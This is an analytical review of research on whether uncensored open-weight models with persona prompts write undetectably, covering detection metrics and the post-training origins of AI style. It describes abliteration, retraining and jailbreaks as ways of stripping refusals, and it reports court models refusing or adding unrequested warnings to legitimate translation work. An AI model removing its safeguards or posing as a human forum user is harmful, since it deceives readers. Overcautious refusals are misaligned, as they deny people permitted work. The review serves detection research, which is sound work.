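# Uncensored Open-Weight Language Models and Persona Prompts: Effects on Writing Style and Detectability

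## The claim about undetectable bots, and the terms it uses

An open-weight language model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Companies usually train these models to refuse harmful requests before releasing them, but users circulate altered copies that rarely refuse, known as uncensored models. Anyone running a model can also give it a persona instruction, a standing text that tells it who to be and how to write, for instance as an ordinary member of an internet forum. People often argue that an uncensored model with a persona instruction produces text that nobody can tell from a person's, and that automated accounts (bots) in online discussions have therefore become undetectable.

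Both forum users and researchers make the claim. Vijeh's *Does Reddit have an astroturfing problem?*, an analysis of possible fake grassroots praise for kitchen knives, quotes a commenter on the technology forum Hacker News who wrote that some models, because they were trained on genuine comments, sound human and can generate a comment history with diverse interests, "making them basically undetectable". *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* (2025) says that early bots repeated themselves, so a simple limit on duplicate messages could catch them, whereas bots that use language models blend in better with genuine users and evade existing detection. *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* (2026) extends the claim to user profiles and patterns of interaction. Both papers make the claim in their introductions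 as background to motivate work on detection, not as a finding.

### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Developers build it in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the training procedure adjusts a network's parameters until the network predicts well which token comes next in a very large body of text. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts the amount of text at trillions of tokens, most of them from the web. Web pages from the archive Common Crawl account for 85% of the three trillion tokens in Dolma, a training collection that its makers published in full. Because the web includes manuals, news reports and forum arguments, the model learns to continue text of all these kinds.

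This stage produces a pretrained model, which many papers call a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later training, explains that a base model continues the user's text rather than answering it. Given a forum post about a dishwasher that will not drain, the model may write a useful reply, but it may just as easily write a second complaint about dishwashers, because many forum threads continue that way.

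Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers first train the model to imitate good answers to sample instructions. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes the next training signal as which answer a person likes better. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several of the model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those preferences. They then use the second model's scores to train the first. Many developers add a further round that rewards correct answers in mathematics or code. The result is an instruction-tuned model, which can follow instructions in a chat. Safety tuning is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests or soften its answers to them.

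### What a download allows

Companies differ in how much access they give to a finished model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) arranges the options on a scale. Near the closed end, people can use the model only through a particular application, such as a chat app. Further along, they can send it requests from their own software through an API, or train it further on the company's terms. Beyond that point, the company publishes the weights, also called parameters, and anyone can run the model on their own computer. Barolo points out that a company can release the complete weights without disclosing the composition of the training data.

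Once a model's weights are out, its maker largely loses control of them. Anyone who downloads them can retrain or edit the model and pass on the altered version, outside any environment the maker monitors. Hosting sites can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a real barrier to casual misuse, but a motivated person can still find a copy elsewhere. When OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warned that determined attackers could retrain them to bypass their refusals, and that the company could then neither add safeguards nor revoke access. People can also uncensor a model without retraining it on new examples, through abliteration, which edits out the internal direction that carries refusals.

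### Who writes the standing instructions

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that someone places before a conversation and that the other party does not see. A persona instruction is all or part of a system prompt. Who controls the system prompt depends on where the model runs.

On a hosted service, several parties give instructions, and the company decides whose take precedence. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, ranks a set of fixed rules first, followed by OpenAI's own system messages, the instructions of the developer who built an application on the model, and those of the user. Lower-ranked instructions cannot override higher-ranked ones, and users may not know that the messages ranked above theirs exist. OpenAI reserves the word "system" for its own messages, but a developer's standing instructions are also commonly called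 a system prompt. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a similar arrangement. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith explain that operators, the businesses and individuals who build on Claude, typically address it through the system prompt and can give it a persona. Operators must first agree to Anthropic's usage policies, and a persona has to stay within them.

When people run a model on their own machine, there is no such ranking of parties, because they write all the standing instructions themselves. OpenAI describes its open-weight models as running "on infrastructure you control", and does not offer them in ChatGPT or through its API. The company's monitoring and account bans don't apply either. The maker's rules survive only through what training left in the weights, and in an uncensored copy somebody has deliberately weakened that. Forum readers see only a comment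 under a username.

### Register and tells

Linguists use the word register for the variety of language that suits a situation, such as formal prose or casual chat. The same person writes "I regret to inform you" in one setting and "sorry, no luck" in another. Instruction-tuned models have a typical register of their own, the assistant register, which is polished, hedged and evenly structured. Take an invented forum thread in which someone asks whether to repair a nine-year-old dishwasher that has stopped draining. A reply in the assistant register might run:

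> Great question! A dishwasher that won't drain often has a simple blockage rather than a serious fault. Start by cleaning the filter, which usually takes only a few minutes. If the pump has failed, however, replacement may be the more practical option, as professional repairs can be costly for an appliance of this age.

The same advice in a casual register:

> had this with my old one, it was just gunk in the filter lol. took me ten min. if its the pump id probably bin it tbh, not worth paying a guy for a 9 yr old machine

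The first version opens with praise, hedges each step and never mentions its writer. The second has three first-person pronouns in three sentences. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Essays from language models contained about half as many pronouns as essays from human users, but 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives. The casual version also says that its writer has a dishwasher, which is false if a program posted it. A persona instruction can change both the style of the writing and the life it implies.

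A tell is a feature of a text that suggests a machine wrote it. The blog post *A Silver Lining of Slop* (2026) lists heavy use of em dashes, stock vocabulary and stock sentence structures, which its author mostly sees in comments on Hacker News and Reddit. WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* adds bold type, emojis and negative parallel structures ("it isn't this, it's that"). People also use em dashes, so a tell doesn't prove that a machine wrote the text. Tells also go out of date. Reinhart, a researcher WHYY interviewed, found that some patterns he identified in earlier versions of ChatGPT have become less common or disappeared in more recent ones.

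Whether a text seems human depends on the register a reader expects. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compared seven instruction-tuned models with human writing and speech in five registers. The models' ranking changed from one register to the next, so a model that resembles human language closely in one register may be among the least human-like in another. A result about essays or news articles may therefore not hold for forum comments.

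### Measuring detection

A detector is software that scores how likely a text is to be machine-written. Some detectors learn from labelled examples, while others measure how predictable the wording is. A person chooses a threshold, and the detector flags every text that scores above it.

The detection rate is the share of machine-written texts that the detector flags. If it flags 80 out of 100 machine-written comments, its detection rate is 80%.

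A detector's false positive rate is the share of human texts that it wrongly flags. On most forums, people write far more comments than bots do, so even a low false positive rate can produce many false flags. Suppose a forum receives 10,000 comments, 200 of them from bots. A detector that catches 80% of bot comments and has a 5% false positive rate would flag 160 bot comments and 490 human ones, so about three quarters of the flagged comments would come from people.

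Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false positive rate, so either figure means little without the other. The AUC, or "area under the curve", summarizes performance across all thresholds as the chance that the detector scores a random machine text above a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For example, suppose a detector gives three machine-written comments the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three human comments 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Of the nine possible machine-human pairs, the machine comment scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

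Even when a detector has a respectable AUC, a moderator can still have to choose between missing machine texts and accusing humans. With these six comments, a moderator who sets the threshold at 0.65 accuses no humans but misses one of the three machine texts. To catch that text as well, the moderator would have to set the threshold just below 0.4 and accuse one of the three humans.

These measures also allow two definitions of "undetectable". In the strict sense, a detector flags machine and human texts at the same rate at every threshold, so its AUC is 0.5. In the looser sense, the detector does better than guessing but catches too few bots at any false positive rate a forum could tolerate. The Hacker News commenter's "basically undetectable" is closer to the looser sense. Both senses also apply to human readers, who catch some machine texts and wrongly accuse some people.

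### The argument in five premises

With the terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. The recognisable AI style comes from post-training. A pretrained model has learned from human writing of every kind, so the polish must have arrived later.
2. Removing refusals removes that style. Refusals and polish both come from post-training, so whoever strips out one strips out the other.
3. An instruction to write casually removes what is left.
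4. Software and readers rely on that style. Without it they have nothing to go on.
5. What holds for one text holds for an account. If no single comment gives a bot away, its whole comment history will not either.

Therefore, bot accounts in online discussion are undetectable.

The conclusion depends on all of these premises. If enough of the style survives both the removal of refusals and the casual instruction, software and readers can still use it to detect bots. If they can use evidence other than style, they may detect bots even when the style is gone. And even if a single comment passes as human, the account that posted it might not.

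The argument also tends to conflate what a model is willing to say, how it says it, and whether anyone can tell that a model wrote it. Both dishwasher replies are harmless, and a model with all its refusals intact could write either, so they differ only in style. Developers treat willingness and style separately. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) places limits on dangerous help among the hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override. Tone and style are defaults, which the context of a conversation can change without an explicit request. In an example from the *Model Spec*, a user who asks for a realistic pirate lifts the default against swearing. The idea that removing refusals removes the style infers a change in style from a change in willingness, so it needs evidence about what the removal does to a model's prose.

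Showing that a bot is hard to detect takes different evidence from showing how it writes, because detectability also depends on who is looking and how much they can see. Someone who scrolls past the casual dishwasher reply has only its 38 words to judge by. A moderator can open the account's history and check whether other posts contradict the reply, for example by saying that the user has always lived in a flat without a dishwasher.

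## Where the recognisable AI style comes from

The first premise is that the recognisable AI style comes from post-training. Some developers publish both a pretrained model and its instruction-tuned version, so researchers can test this by giving both the same task and comparing the results. These comparisons largely support the premise, since most of the assistant register comes from post-training. But software can still distinguish a pretrained model's text from human text.

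### The assistant register, measured

For *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts, including academic articles, fiction, blogs and television scripts. They gave six models the first passage, asked for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction, and compared the results with the second passage. The models were two pretrained versions of Meta's Llama 3, their instruction-tuned counterparts, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, which are also instruction-tuned. The researchers dropped every text for which any model refused or wrote something unusable, which left 8,290.

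They then counted 66 features of grammar and rhetoric from a list by the linguist Douglas Biber. GPT-4o used present participial clauses at 5.3 times the human rate. One of its sentences contains two: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." It also used 2.1 times as many nominalizations, nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development" or "robustness". The instruction-tuned Llama models showed the same tendencies, while the pretrained ones stayed much closer to human rates. The instruction-tuned models produced this dense, noun-heavy prose even when the passage they had to continue was informal.

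GPT-4o also used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as the human writers and "tapestry" 155 times as often, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts. Such words would seem odd in a news report, though not in a novel. The pretrained models' word choice was closer to that of the human texts, so Reinhart and colleagues attributed the difference to post-training rather than to the text the models had first learned from. The larger Llama and GPT models had mostly the same habits as the smaller ones, so a more capable model doesn't automatically write more like a person.

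*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) compared a wider range of models and found that a pretrained Llama 3.1 came closest to human style overall. According to a related paper, *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), the benchmark shows that pretrained models are generally closer to human style than instruction-tuned ones, but also that there is no single "AI language". Each model departs from human style in its own way, which also varies by genre. The assistant register is therefore a set of overlapping habits, and a given model may have only some of them.

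These habits also appear when a model only edits. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, models asked to make minimal edits to people's essays still cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%. When people revised essays themselves, the share of any part of speech typically changed by less than 5%.

### How much post-training changes

An early attempt to measure the change found it to be small. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had an instruction-tuned model answer questions, then checked how highly the pretrained version ranked each token of the answer, given the question and the preceding tokens. Across 1,000 examples, the pretrained model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. For three pairs of models, they classed only 5% to 7% of tokens as clearly shifted.

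Lin and colleagues found that most of the shifted tokens were stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and "Remember", or words of apology and refusal, such as "sorry" and "cannot". The polished dishwasher reply, with "Great question!" and "however", contains two of their examples. They concluded that post-training mainly teaches a model how to sound like an assistant, and that the model has most of its knowledge before post-training.

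The low percentage can understate how much instruction tuning changes the style, because at every step the pretrained model was continuing text that the instruction-tuned model had begun. A pretrained model will carry on politely after an opening such as "Thank you for asking!", but on its own it might never have opened that way. The shifts were also largest near the start of an answer, where they affect everything that follows. Even 5% of a 400-token answer is 20 tokens, which is enough for a reader to notice.

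Later work has found changes well beyond connectives and courtesies, including changes in sentence structure, such as the participial clauses and nominalizations that Reinhart and colleagues counted. *llm style*, Reinhart's annotated reading list, describes a 2026 study by Ming, Hernandez and Juzek, who found that instruction-tuned models use more words of Romance origin than their pretrained versions, with few exceptions. The researchers suggest that such words sound formal and prestigious. Reinhart wants to see more of their data before judging the claim.

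### What in post-training could cause it

The example answers used in post-training often come from another model. *SCAR* (2024), a paper on choosing such examples, compares model-written answers with human ones. Answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to follow one structure, with bullet points and similar transitional phrases, while the human answers came from many writers and varied more. A model trained on thousands of machine-written answers will probably pick up their layout and transitions as well as their content.

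Preference ratings could then strengthen some of these habits. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of a small Llama model the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts to complete. The pretrained model used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words and the instruction-tuned model 51.4 times, while "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. Of the 814 words that became significantly more frequent, 813 were also more frequent than in the abstracts' real second halves.

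To see whether raters' tastes could explain this, Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people, mostly from African countries, because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. Participants chose between pairs of abstracts that were similar in length and content, one with many of the suspect words and one with few. After the researchers excluded careless participants, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 choices favoured the version with more of the words. No single rater would notice so slight a preference, but a training procedure that optimizes for ratings can amplify it into a strong tendency. The experiment shows that raters lean towards these words, as this explanation requires, but it doesn't show that training amplified the preference in Llama, whose two versions differ in other ways too.

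Newer models may owe part of their style to a different kind of training. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, examined leading models' writing in chat, coding and essays. They found that many models produced more hard-to-read constructions than human writers, including stacked nouns ("reader-patience budget") and nouns used as verbs ("calendar it"). According to *llm style*, they also trained a model with a penalty on length, and it began to use some of the denser constructions more. They suspect that training for mathematics, code and reasoning favours dense prose in a similar way. Post-training would still be the source, but the resulting style has little in common with phrases such as "the camaraderie was palpable".

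Limits on content may also narrow a model's writing. *llm style* reports that Hamilton and Mimno (2026) generated 20,000 stories with four models, and nearly 90% contained stock elements such as a character called Elias, a lighthouse or a clockmaker. These elements are rare in the training data of the one model whose data are public. Most stories in those data involve copyrighted characters or adult content. Post-training may teach models to avoid both, which would leave them with a small range of safe material.

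None of this research shows how much each factor contributes to the style. Reinhart and colleagues say they can't determine the cause more precisely because companies rarely document their post-training in enough detail.

### One opening, three continuations

Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested the premise more directly in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* by asking whether post-training also makes text easier to detect. They took 500 openings from human texts, 100 each from scientific abstracts, creative fiction, opinion pieces, college essays and news articles. For each opening, they compared three continuations, one by the original author, one by a pretrained model and one by the instruction-tuned version of the same model. The models included versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and OLMo. Because longer texts can be easier to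 classify, they kept a machine continuation only if its length was within 20% of the human one.

Their first measure, overlap density, captures how much of a text's wording also occurs in a large body of human writing. Starting from each word in turn, they found the longest run of words that appears somewhere in that body of writing, and then averaged the lengths:

overlap density = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_N) / N

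N is the number of words in the text, ℓ₁ is the length of the longest matching run that starts at the first word, ℓ₂ is the same for the second word, and so on. For example, if the longest runs that the sentence "the pump was full of gunk" shares with the collection are "the pump was full", "full of" and "gunk", then the longest runs starting at each of its six words are 4, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 words long. The overlap density is therefore 13/6, or about 2.2.

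The collection held about 3.5 terabytes of text, nearly all of it from before 2023, so it contained little writing by chatbots. In all five kinds of text, the human continuations scored highest and the instruction-tuned ones lowest:

| Kind of text | Human | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 12.22 | 8.82 | 6.25 |
| Creative fiction | 10.27 | 6.76 | 5.16 |
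| Opinion pieces | 6.11 | 5.11 | 4.78 |
| College essays | 10.73 | 5.70 | 4.87 |
| News articles | 11.74 | 7.78 | 5.34 |

The human lead is partly due to overlap between the collection and the test. They share some sources, including the essay website and Reddit, so the collection probably contains some of the human continuations word for word. The gap between the two kinds of model is more informative, although a pretrained model may also have memorized some of these texts and repeated parts of them. The gap was small for opinion pieces, where the collection had less directly matching material.

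The difference was much starker on the second measure, detection. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 98.5% of the instruction-tuned continuations but only 9.2% of the pretrained ones. GPTZero, another commercial detector, flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. Pretrained models sometimes ramble or repeat themselves, which might have distorted the comparison, so Anand and colleagues first filtered out such continuations.

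Fast-DetectGPT, which scores how predictable the wording is, was the only detector that did not flag the instruction-tuned texts more often than the pretrained ones. Anand and colleagues dismiss it as unreliable because it wrongly flagged more human texts. That isn't entirely convincing, because in their own test of detector quality it averaged 87.5% accuracy, while Binoculars, which did flag the instruction-tuned texts more often, averaged 81.5%. The exception may instead indicate that detectors that measure different things can give different results on pretrained text.

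The comparison also had a flaw, which the paper acknowledges. The pretrained models received plain text to continue, whereas the instruction-tuned models received a chat request, such as to write a news article on a given subject with a given opening. Some of the difference could come from the form of the request. As a check, the researchers gave both versions of three models the same plain text. The instruction-tuned versions' detection rates were still higher, by 30.8 percentage points for a Qwen model, 50.7 for a Llama model and 89.9 for a Gemma model. The form of the request therefore mattered, quite a lot for some models, but it doesn't account for the whole difference.

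Anand and colleagues also found that in many models, part of the style has a signature that can be located inside the model. They could not trace the style to any single ingredient of post-training. The five kinds of text they studied did not include forum comments.

### A detector that catches pretrained models

A detector can usually identify pretrained text, so the premise does not strongly support the claim about undetectable bots. In *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection*, Basani and Chen (2025) trained a single detector on human texts and on texts from eight versions of OLMo 3, a family of models whose makers publish versions from every stage of training. They then tested it on texts held back from training. Its accuracy was lowest for the pretrained model, at 97.33%, and reached 100% for some of the post-trained versions.

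Their detector, DivEye, uses a small language model to calculate each token's surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. It does not look for particular words or constructions. With logarithms to base 2, a token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprisal of about 10. In the casual dishwasher reply, "gunk" would have a much higher surprisal than "the". DivEye then summarises how surprisal varies over the text in nine numbers, including its average, its spread and how abruptly it changes from one token to the next. Basani and Chen argue that surprisal varies more in human writing, which mixes routine phrasing with bursts of unexpected wording, than in machine text.

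Both studies found that post-training makes text easier to detect, and both included OLMo 3 among their models. They differ over how detectable pretrained models' text is, most likely because the detectors had learned different things. Commercial detectors seem to have learned mostly the assistant register, the style of nearly all the machine text that people use. Anand and colleagues suggest that detectors may exploit the narrowness of that style. Pretrained models' text largely lacks this style, so Pangram and GPTZero rarely flag it. DivEye learned from examples of pretrained models' text, so it could detect statistical traces that remain without the assistant register.

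Other studies have found such traces. *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* (Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares, 2024) compared news articles by six models with human ones. The models' sentences varied less in length and clustered between 10 and 30 tokens. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) confirms that these were pretrained models, so post-training can't explain the difference. Reinhart and colleagues noticed that pretrained models tend to repeat themselves. One Llama text used the name "Deborah" 308 times. Their simple classifier, which adds up the evidence from each grammatical feature separately, told the pretrained Llama models' text from human text only about 75% of the time. A classifier that could also use combinations of features did much better, which suggests that the traces exist but are subtler than the overuse of words like "tapestry".

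Subtle traces are harder to use in practice. Basani and Chen tested their detector, DivEye, on the same models that had produced its training texts, which are nearly ideal conditions. On a broader benchmark, its accuracy was 75.91% for text from a model it had not trained on. The classifiers that Reinhart and colleagues trained on pretrained Llama text did no better than guessing on scientific abstracts written by GPT-3.5. Short texts are also harder to classify. On the broader benchmark, DivEye's AUC was 0.88 with 256 tokens but only 0.62 with 10, and many forum comments are short.

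Some familiar tells may be present before post-training. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) compared essays on ten topics by the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of a Llama 3.1 model. The pretrained version used four em dashes in 8,186 words and the instruction-tuned version used none. The pretrained version also used more Markdown, the markup for bold type and bullet points, with 28 instances against 5. These counts are tiny, but they show that post-training can suppress a tell as well as strengthen one. Pretraining may also contribute more to the AI style than it used to. Milička and colleagues found that davinci-002, an old pretrained model from OpenAI, matched human style very well, and they suggest this is partly because its training data contained no text from earlier language models. The training data of newer models is less likely to be free of such text.

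Pretrained models also make poor forum bots, even if their style is human. When Anand and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare the continuations, it chose the instruction-tuned model's over the pretrained model's about 94% of the time for fluency and 97% for relevance, with ties counted as half. Someone who wants a bot to reply to other people's comments therefore has good reason to choose an instruction-tuned model. An uncensored copy of such a model has been through the same post-training, and removing its refusals may have left the other effects of that training in place.

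## What removing refusals changes in a model's writing, and what it leaves

There is little evidence for the second premise, that removing a model's refusals also removes its polished style. Two studies of abliterated models found side effects on the models' writing, but neither found a shift towards casual prose. Retraining a model on new examples can change its style much more, but the new style comes from those examples rather than from the loss of refusals.

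### What counts as uncensored

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey by the AI security company 10a Labs, uses "uncensored" only for models whose weights have been deliberately changed to remove refusals. Switching off a separate filter that screens requests or answers doesn't count.

A pretrained model also refuses little, because nobody has trained it to refuse. But it mostly lacks the assistant register too, so it can't show how an assistant writes after losing its refusals. Some research groups the two kinds of model together. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) counted more than 11,000 uncensored models, defined as models without proper safeguards, whatever the reason. The most downloaded, at over 19 million times, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, a pretrained model. Anyone who takes its writing as typical of uncensored models will overestimate how human they sound.

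A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. It works only in the conversation where someone uses it and leaves the weights unchanged. Some official releases refuse very little even without alteration. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, for example, refused nothing in a test on disturbing criminal-court texts.

### Three methods with different effects on style

People uncensor models in three main ways. Abliteration edits out a direction, which is a pattern in the numbers that a model computes as it processes text. Retraining trains a model further on example answers that either contain no refusals or are harmful. Merging blends the weights of an uncensored model with those of another model, often to add an ability such as reasoning.

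People who abliterate a model usually want to change its refusals and nothing else. To check this, they can compare how the original and the altered model would begin their answers to harmless requests. The evaluation in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) used 100 such requests and a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) log (P(i) / Q(i))

P(i) and Q(i) are the probabilities that the two models give to token i as the first token of the answer, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Identical predictions give 0. In the evaluation, values below 0.1 count as excellent preservation and values above 1 as a significant shift. Suppose one model begins half its answers with "Great" and half with "A", while the other begins 40% with "Great" and 60% with "A". With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6), or about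 0.02.

A low divergence therefore means the altered model still opens its answers much as the original did, including with stock phrases like "Great question!" if the original used them. However, the check covers only one token of an answer that may run to hundreds, so it can't show whether the rest keeps the original's register.

Retraining can affect style much more, especially when it starts from a pretrained model. Lin, Li and colleagues describe one such model, Nous-Capybara-7B-V1.9, whose makers trained Mistral-7B-v0.1 on three collections of example answers with safety-related content removed. It never went through a company's post-training, so it had no official style to begin with. Its register therefore depends mainly on who or what wrote the example answers, not on the absence of refusals. A merged model probably takes its style from the models that went into it.

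### How many there are, and what people build with them

10a Labs searched Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, for uncensored models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies, most of them compressed by other users to run on ordinary computers. Three accounts made 52% of the copies.

People published about 89 new uncensored models a month until November 2025, when a new tool largely automated abliteration. Over the next four and a half months, they published about 338 a month, and the tool accounted for more than half of the new models in early 2026. The number has probably kept growing. Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as uncensored in July 2026 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*), although a count of tags isn't directly comparable with 10a Labs' classification.

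10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model. General-purpose chatbots were the largest group at 37%, followed by cybersecurity tools and document processing at 16% each. 10a Labs classed 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware, and the other 75% as ambiguous, because they could serve legitimate or harmful ends.

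The Dolphin family of models powered 30% of the applications. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to convenience, since a popular program for running models locally offers Dolphin by default. A few families account for much of the use, which could make detection easier because detectors usually do better on text from models they were trained on.

These figures are rough because GPT-5 did the classifying and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgements. The survey also covers only public code. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* notes that people run open-weight models on their own machines, which makes it hard to get a full picture of how they use them.

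### A matter of degree

Models labeled "uncensored" differ a good deal in what they will do. For *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), Sokhansanj catalogued 8,608 repositories of modified models and tested 20 representative models on unsafe requests, such as those for election disinformation or criminal instructions. According to 10a Labs' summary, the uncensored models complied with 74.1% of these requests, so about a quarter still failed. Sokhansanj found that size made little difference, with some 14-billion-parameter models complying at least as often as 70-billion-parameter versions.

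Some sellers keep certain limits. 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a start-up called Abliteration that removed the refusals from the Chinese model GLM-5.3. The company advertises the modified model for offensive hacking and security tests, but says its models won't produce text involving child sexual abuse or self-harm.

These differences hardly matter for a bot that posts ordinary comments. It matters more whether removing refusals also changes how a model writes when responding to requests that the original model would have answered.

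### Court texts: refusals disappeared, disclaimers mostly stayed

Staff at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court use language models on the court's own computers to draft translations and summaries. Criminal cases can include detailed descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, and models sometimes refuse to process them or add unrequested warnings. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from 100 severe extracts from public rulings, with 5,200 requests to translate or summarise them in German, French, Italian or English.

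The researchers ran each request three times on five official models. Three other language models judged whether each response was a refusal and whether it contained a disclaimer, meaning a warning about the sensitive content. The table gives the percentage of responses that were refusals and the percentage that contained disclaimers.

| Model | Refusals in summaries | Refusals in translations | Disclaimers in summaries | Disclaimers in translations |
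|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.2 | 6.4 | 3.7 | 9.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 14.7 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Apertus 70B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 10.5 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 8.2 | 26.5 |

Even before anyone alters a model, how often it refuses may not match how cautiously it writes. GPT-OSS refused most often but added practically no disclaimers, while Gemma 4 almost never refused but attached disclaimers to more than a quarter of its translations.

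Wuhrmann and colleagues then abliterated Llama 3.3, the only one of the five models that often both refused and added disclaimers. Its refusal rate fell from 6.8% to 0, but its disclaimer rate fell only from 7.9% to 5.1%. The 7.9% is hard to reconcile with the table, where Llama's two disclaimer rates average about 6.6%, but most of the disclaimers remained by either figure. The three judges also agreed less about disclaimers than about refusals, so the size of the drop is approximate.

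This result counts against the second premise. Adding disclaimers is probably the habit in the assistant register most closely related to refusing, because the same sensitive content triggers both. If abliteration leaves most disclaimers in place, there is little reason to expect it to remove habits unrelated to sensitive content, such as noun-heavy sentences or frequent use of "tapestry".

Other measures also changed little. The altered model scored 92.5 on a test of following instructions, up from 92.0, and its translation quality fell by less than 0.1 on a five-point scale. An IT practitioner at the court who tried the altered model informally found it wordier, which would make its writing less like a typical forum comment.

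The score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by 7.1 points from 71.5. The share of harmful requests that succeeded on HarmBench rose from 14.5% to 55.5%. A different abliterated version of the same Llama model, which anyone can download, reached 82.5%. So copies made from one original by the same general method can differ widely in how many harmful requests they fulfill.

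### What a system prompt could do instead

The researchers also tried to solve the court's problem without altering the model. They tested several system prompts on 500 requests, half of which had previously led Llama to refuse or add a disclaimer. A single sentence identifying the model as an assistant at the court halved the refusal rate. A longer prompt that explicitly authorised the model to reproduce sensitive material mainly reduced disclaimers and had only a moderate effect on refusals. They ran each prompt only once per request and say a larger study should confirm the effects.

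The experiment again suggests that refusals and disclaimers are partly separate, since different instructions affected them differently. It also shows that people can sometimes reduce refusals a good deal by explaining the context, without using an uncensored model.

Refusals are not entirely consistent. Most of the requests that set off a refusal or a disclaimer did so in only one or two of the three runs, so someone who tries a request once and gets an answer may wrongly conclude that the model never refuses it. Refusal rates also varied by language, with Llama refusing 13.6% of requests to translate into French but only 1.9% of those into German.

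The court has a legitimate need for models that don't refuse. Its staff have to read and translate descriptions of crimes, and a summary that leaves out details of an offence can mislead them. Wuhrmann and colleagues recommend abliteration for this work, but because it makes a model less safe, they kept the altered model behind the court's access controls and didn't release it.

### Stock picks: fewer words of doubt, more concessions

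The court study measured disclaimers but not ordinary style. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, came closer to measuring style by counting words in answers to a task that no model refused. The models played the research director of an investment fund and predicted whether a share would rise or fall over the following week. Each model received the same analysts' reports on 60 companies listed in Warsaw, covering 18 weeks, and answered five times for each company and week. Two official models and an abliterated version of each made 21,600 decisions in total.

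The official models, a Gemma 4 and a Qwen3, never refused in 10,800 decisions. There were no refusals for abliteration to remove, so any difference between an official model and its altered copy had to be a side effect.

Each model had to make a prediction and write a one-sentence "confession" giving the best argument against its own decision. In these confessions, Fafuła counted words of doubt, such as those for risk and uncertainty, and concessive words, such as "although", "despite" and "but". The table shows how many there were per 100 words.

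| Model | Words of doubt | Concessive words |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, official | 3.68 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 4, abliterated | 2.73 | 2.18 |
| Qwen3, official | 3.46 | 1.29 |
| Qwen3, abliterated | 1.29 | 2.28 |

In both pairs, the abliterated model used fewer words of doubt and more concessions. Its one-sentence confessions were also noticeably longer, by an average of 4.0 words for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen.

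The abliterated models were more optimistic too. They predicted a rise more often than the official ones, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen, and the difference held whether the market rose or fell that week. Of the three main predictions registered before the experiment, the results clearly confirmed only this one. Stated confidence changed inconsistently, falling by 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1 for Gemma and rising by 0.109 for Qwen.

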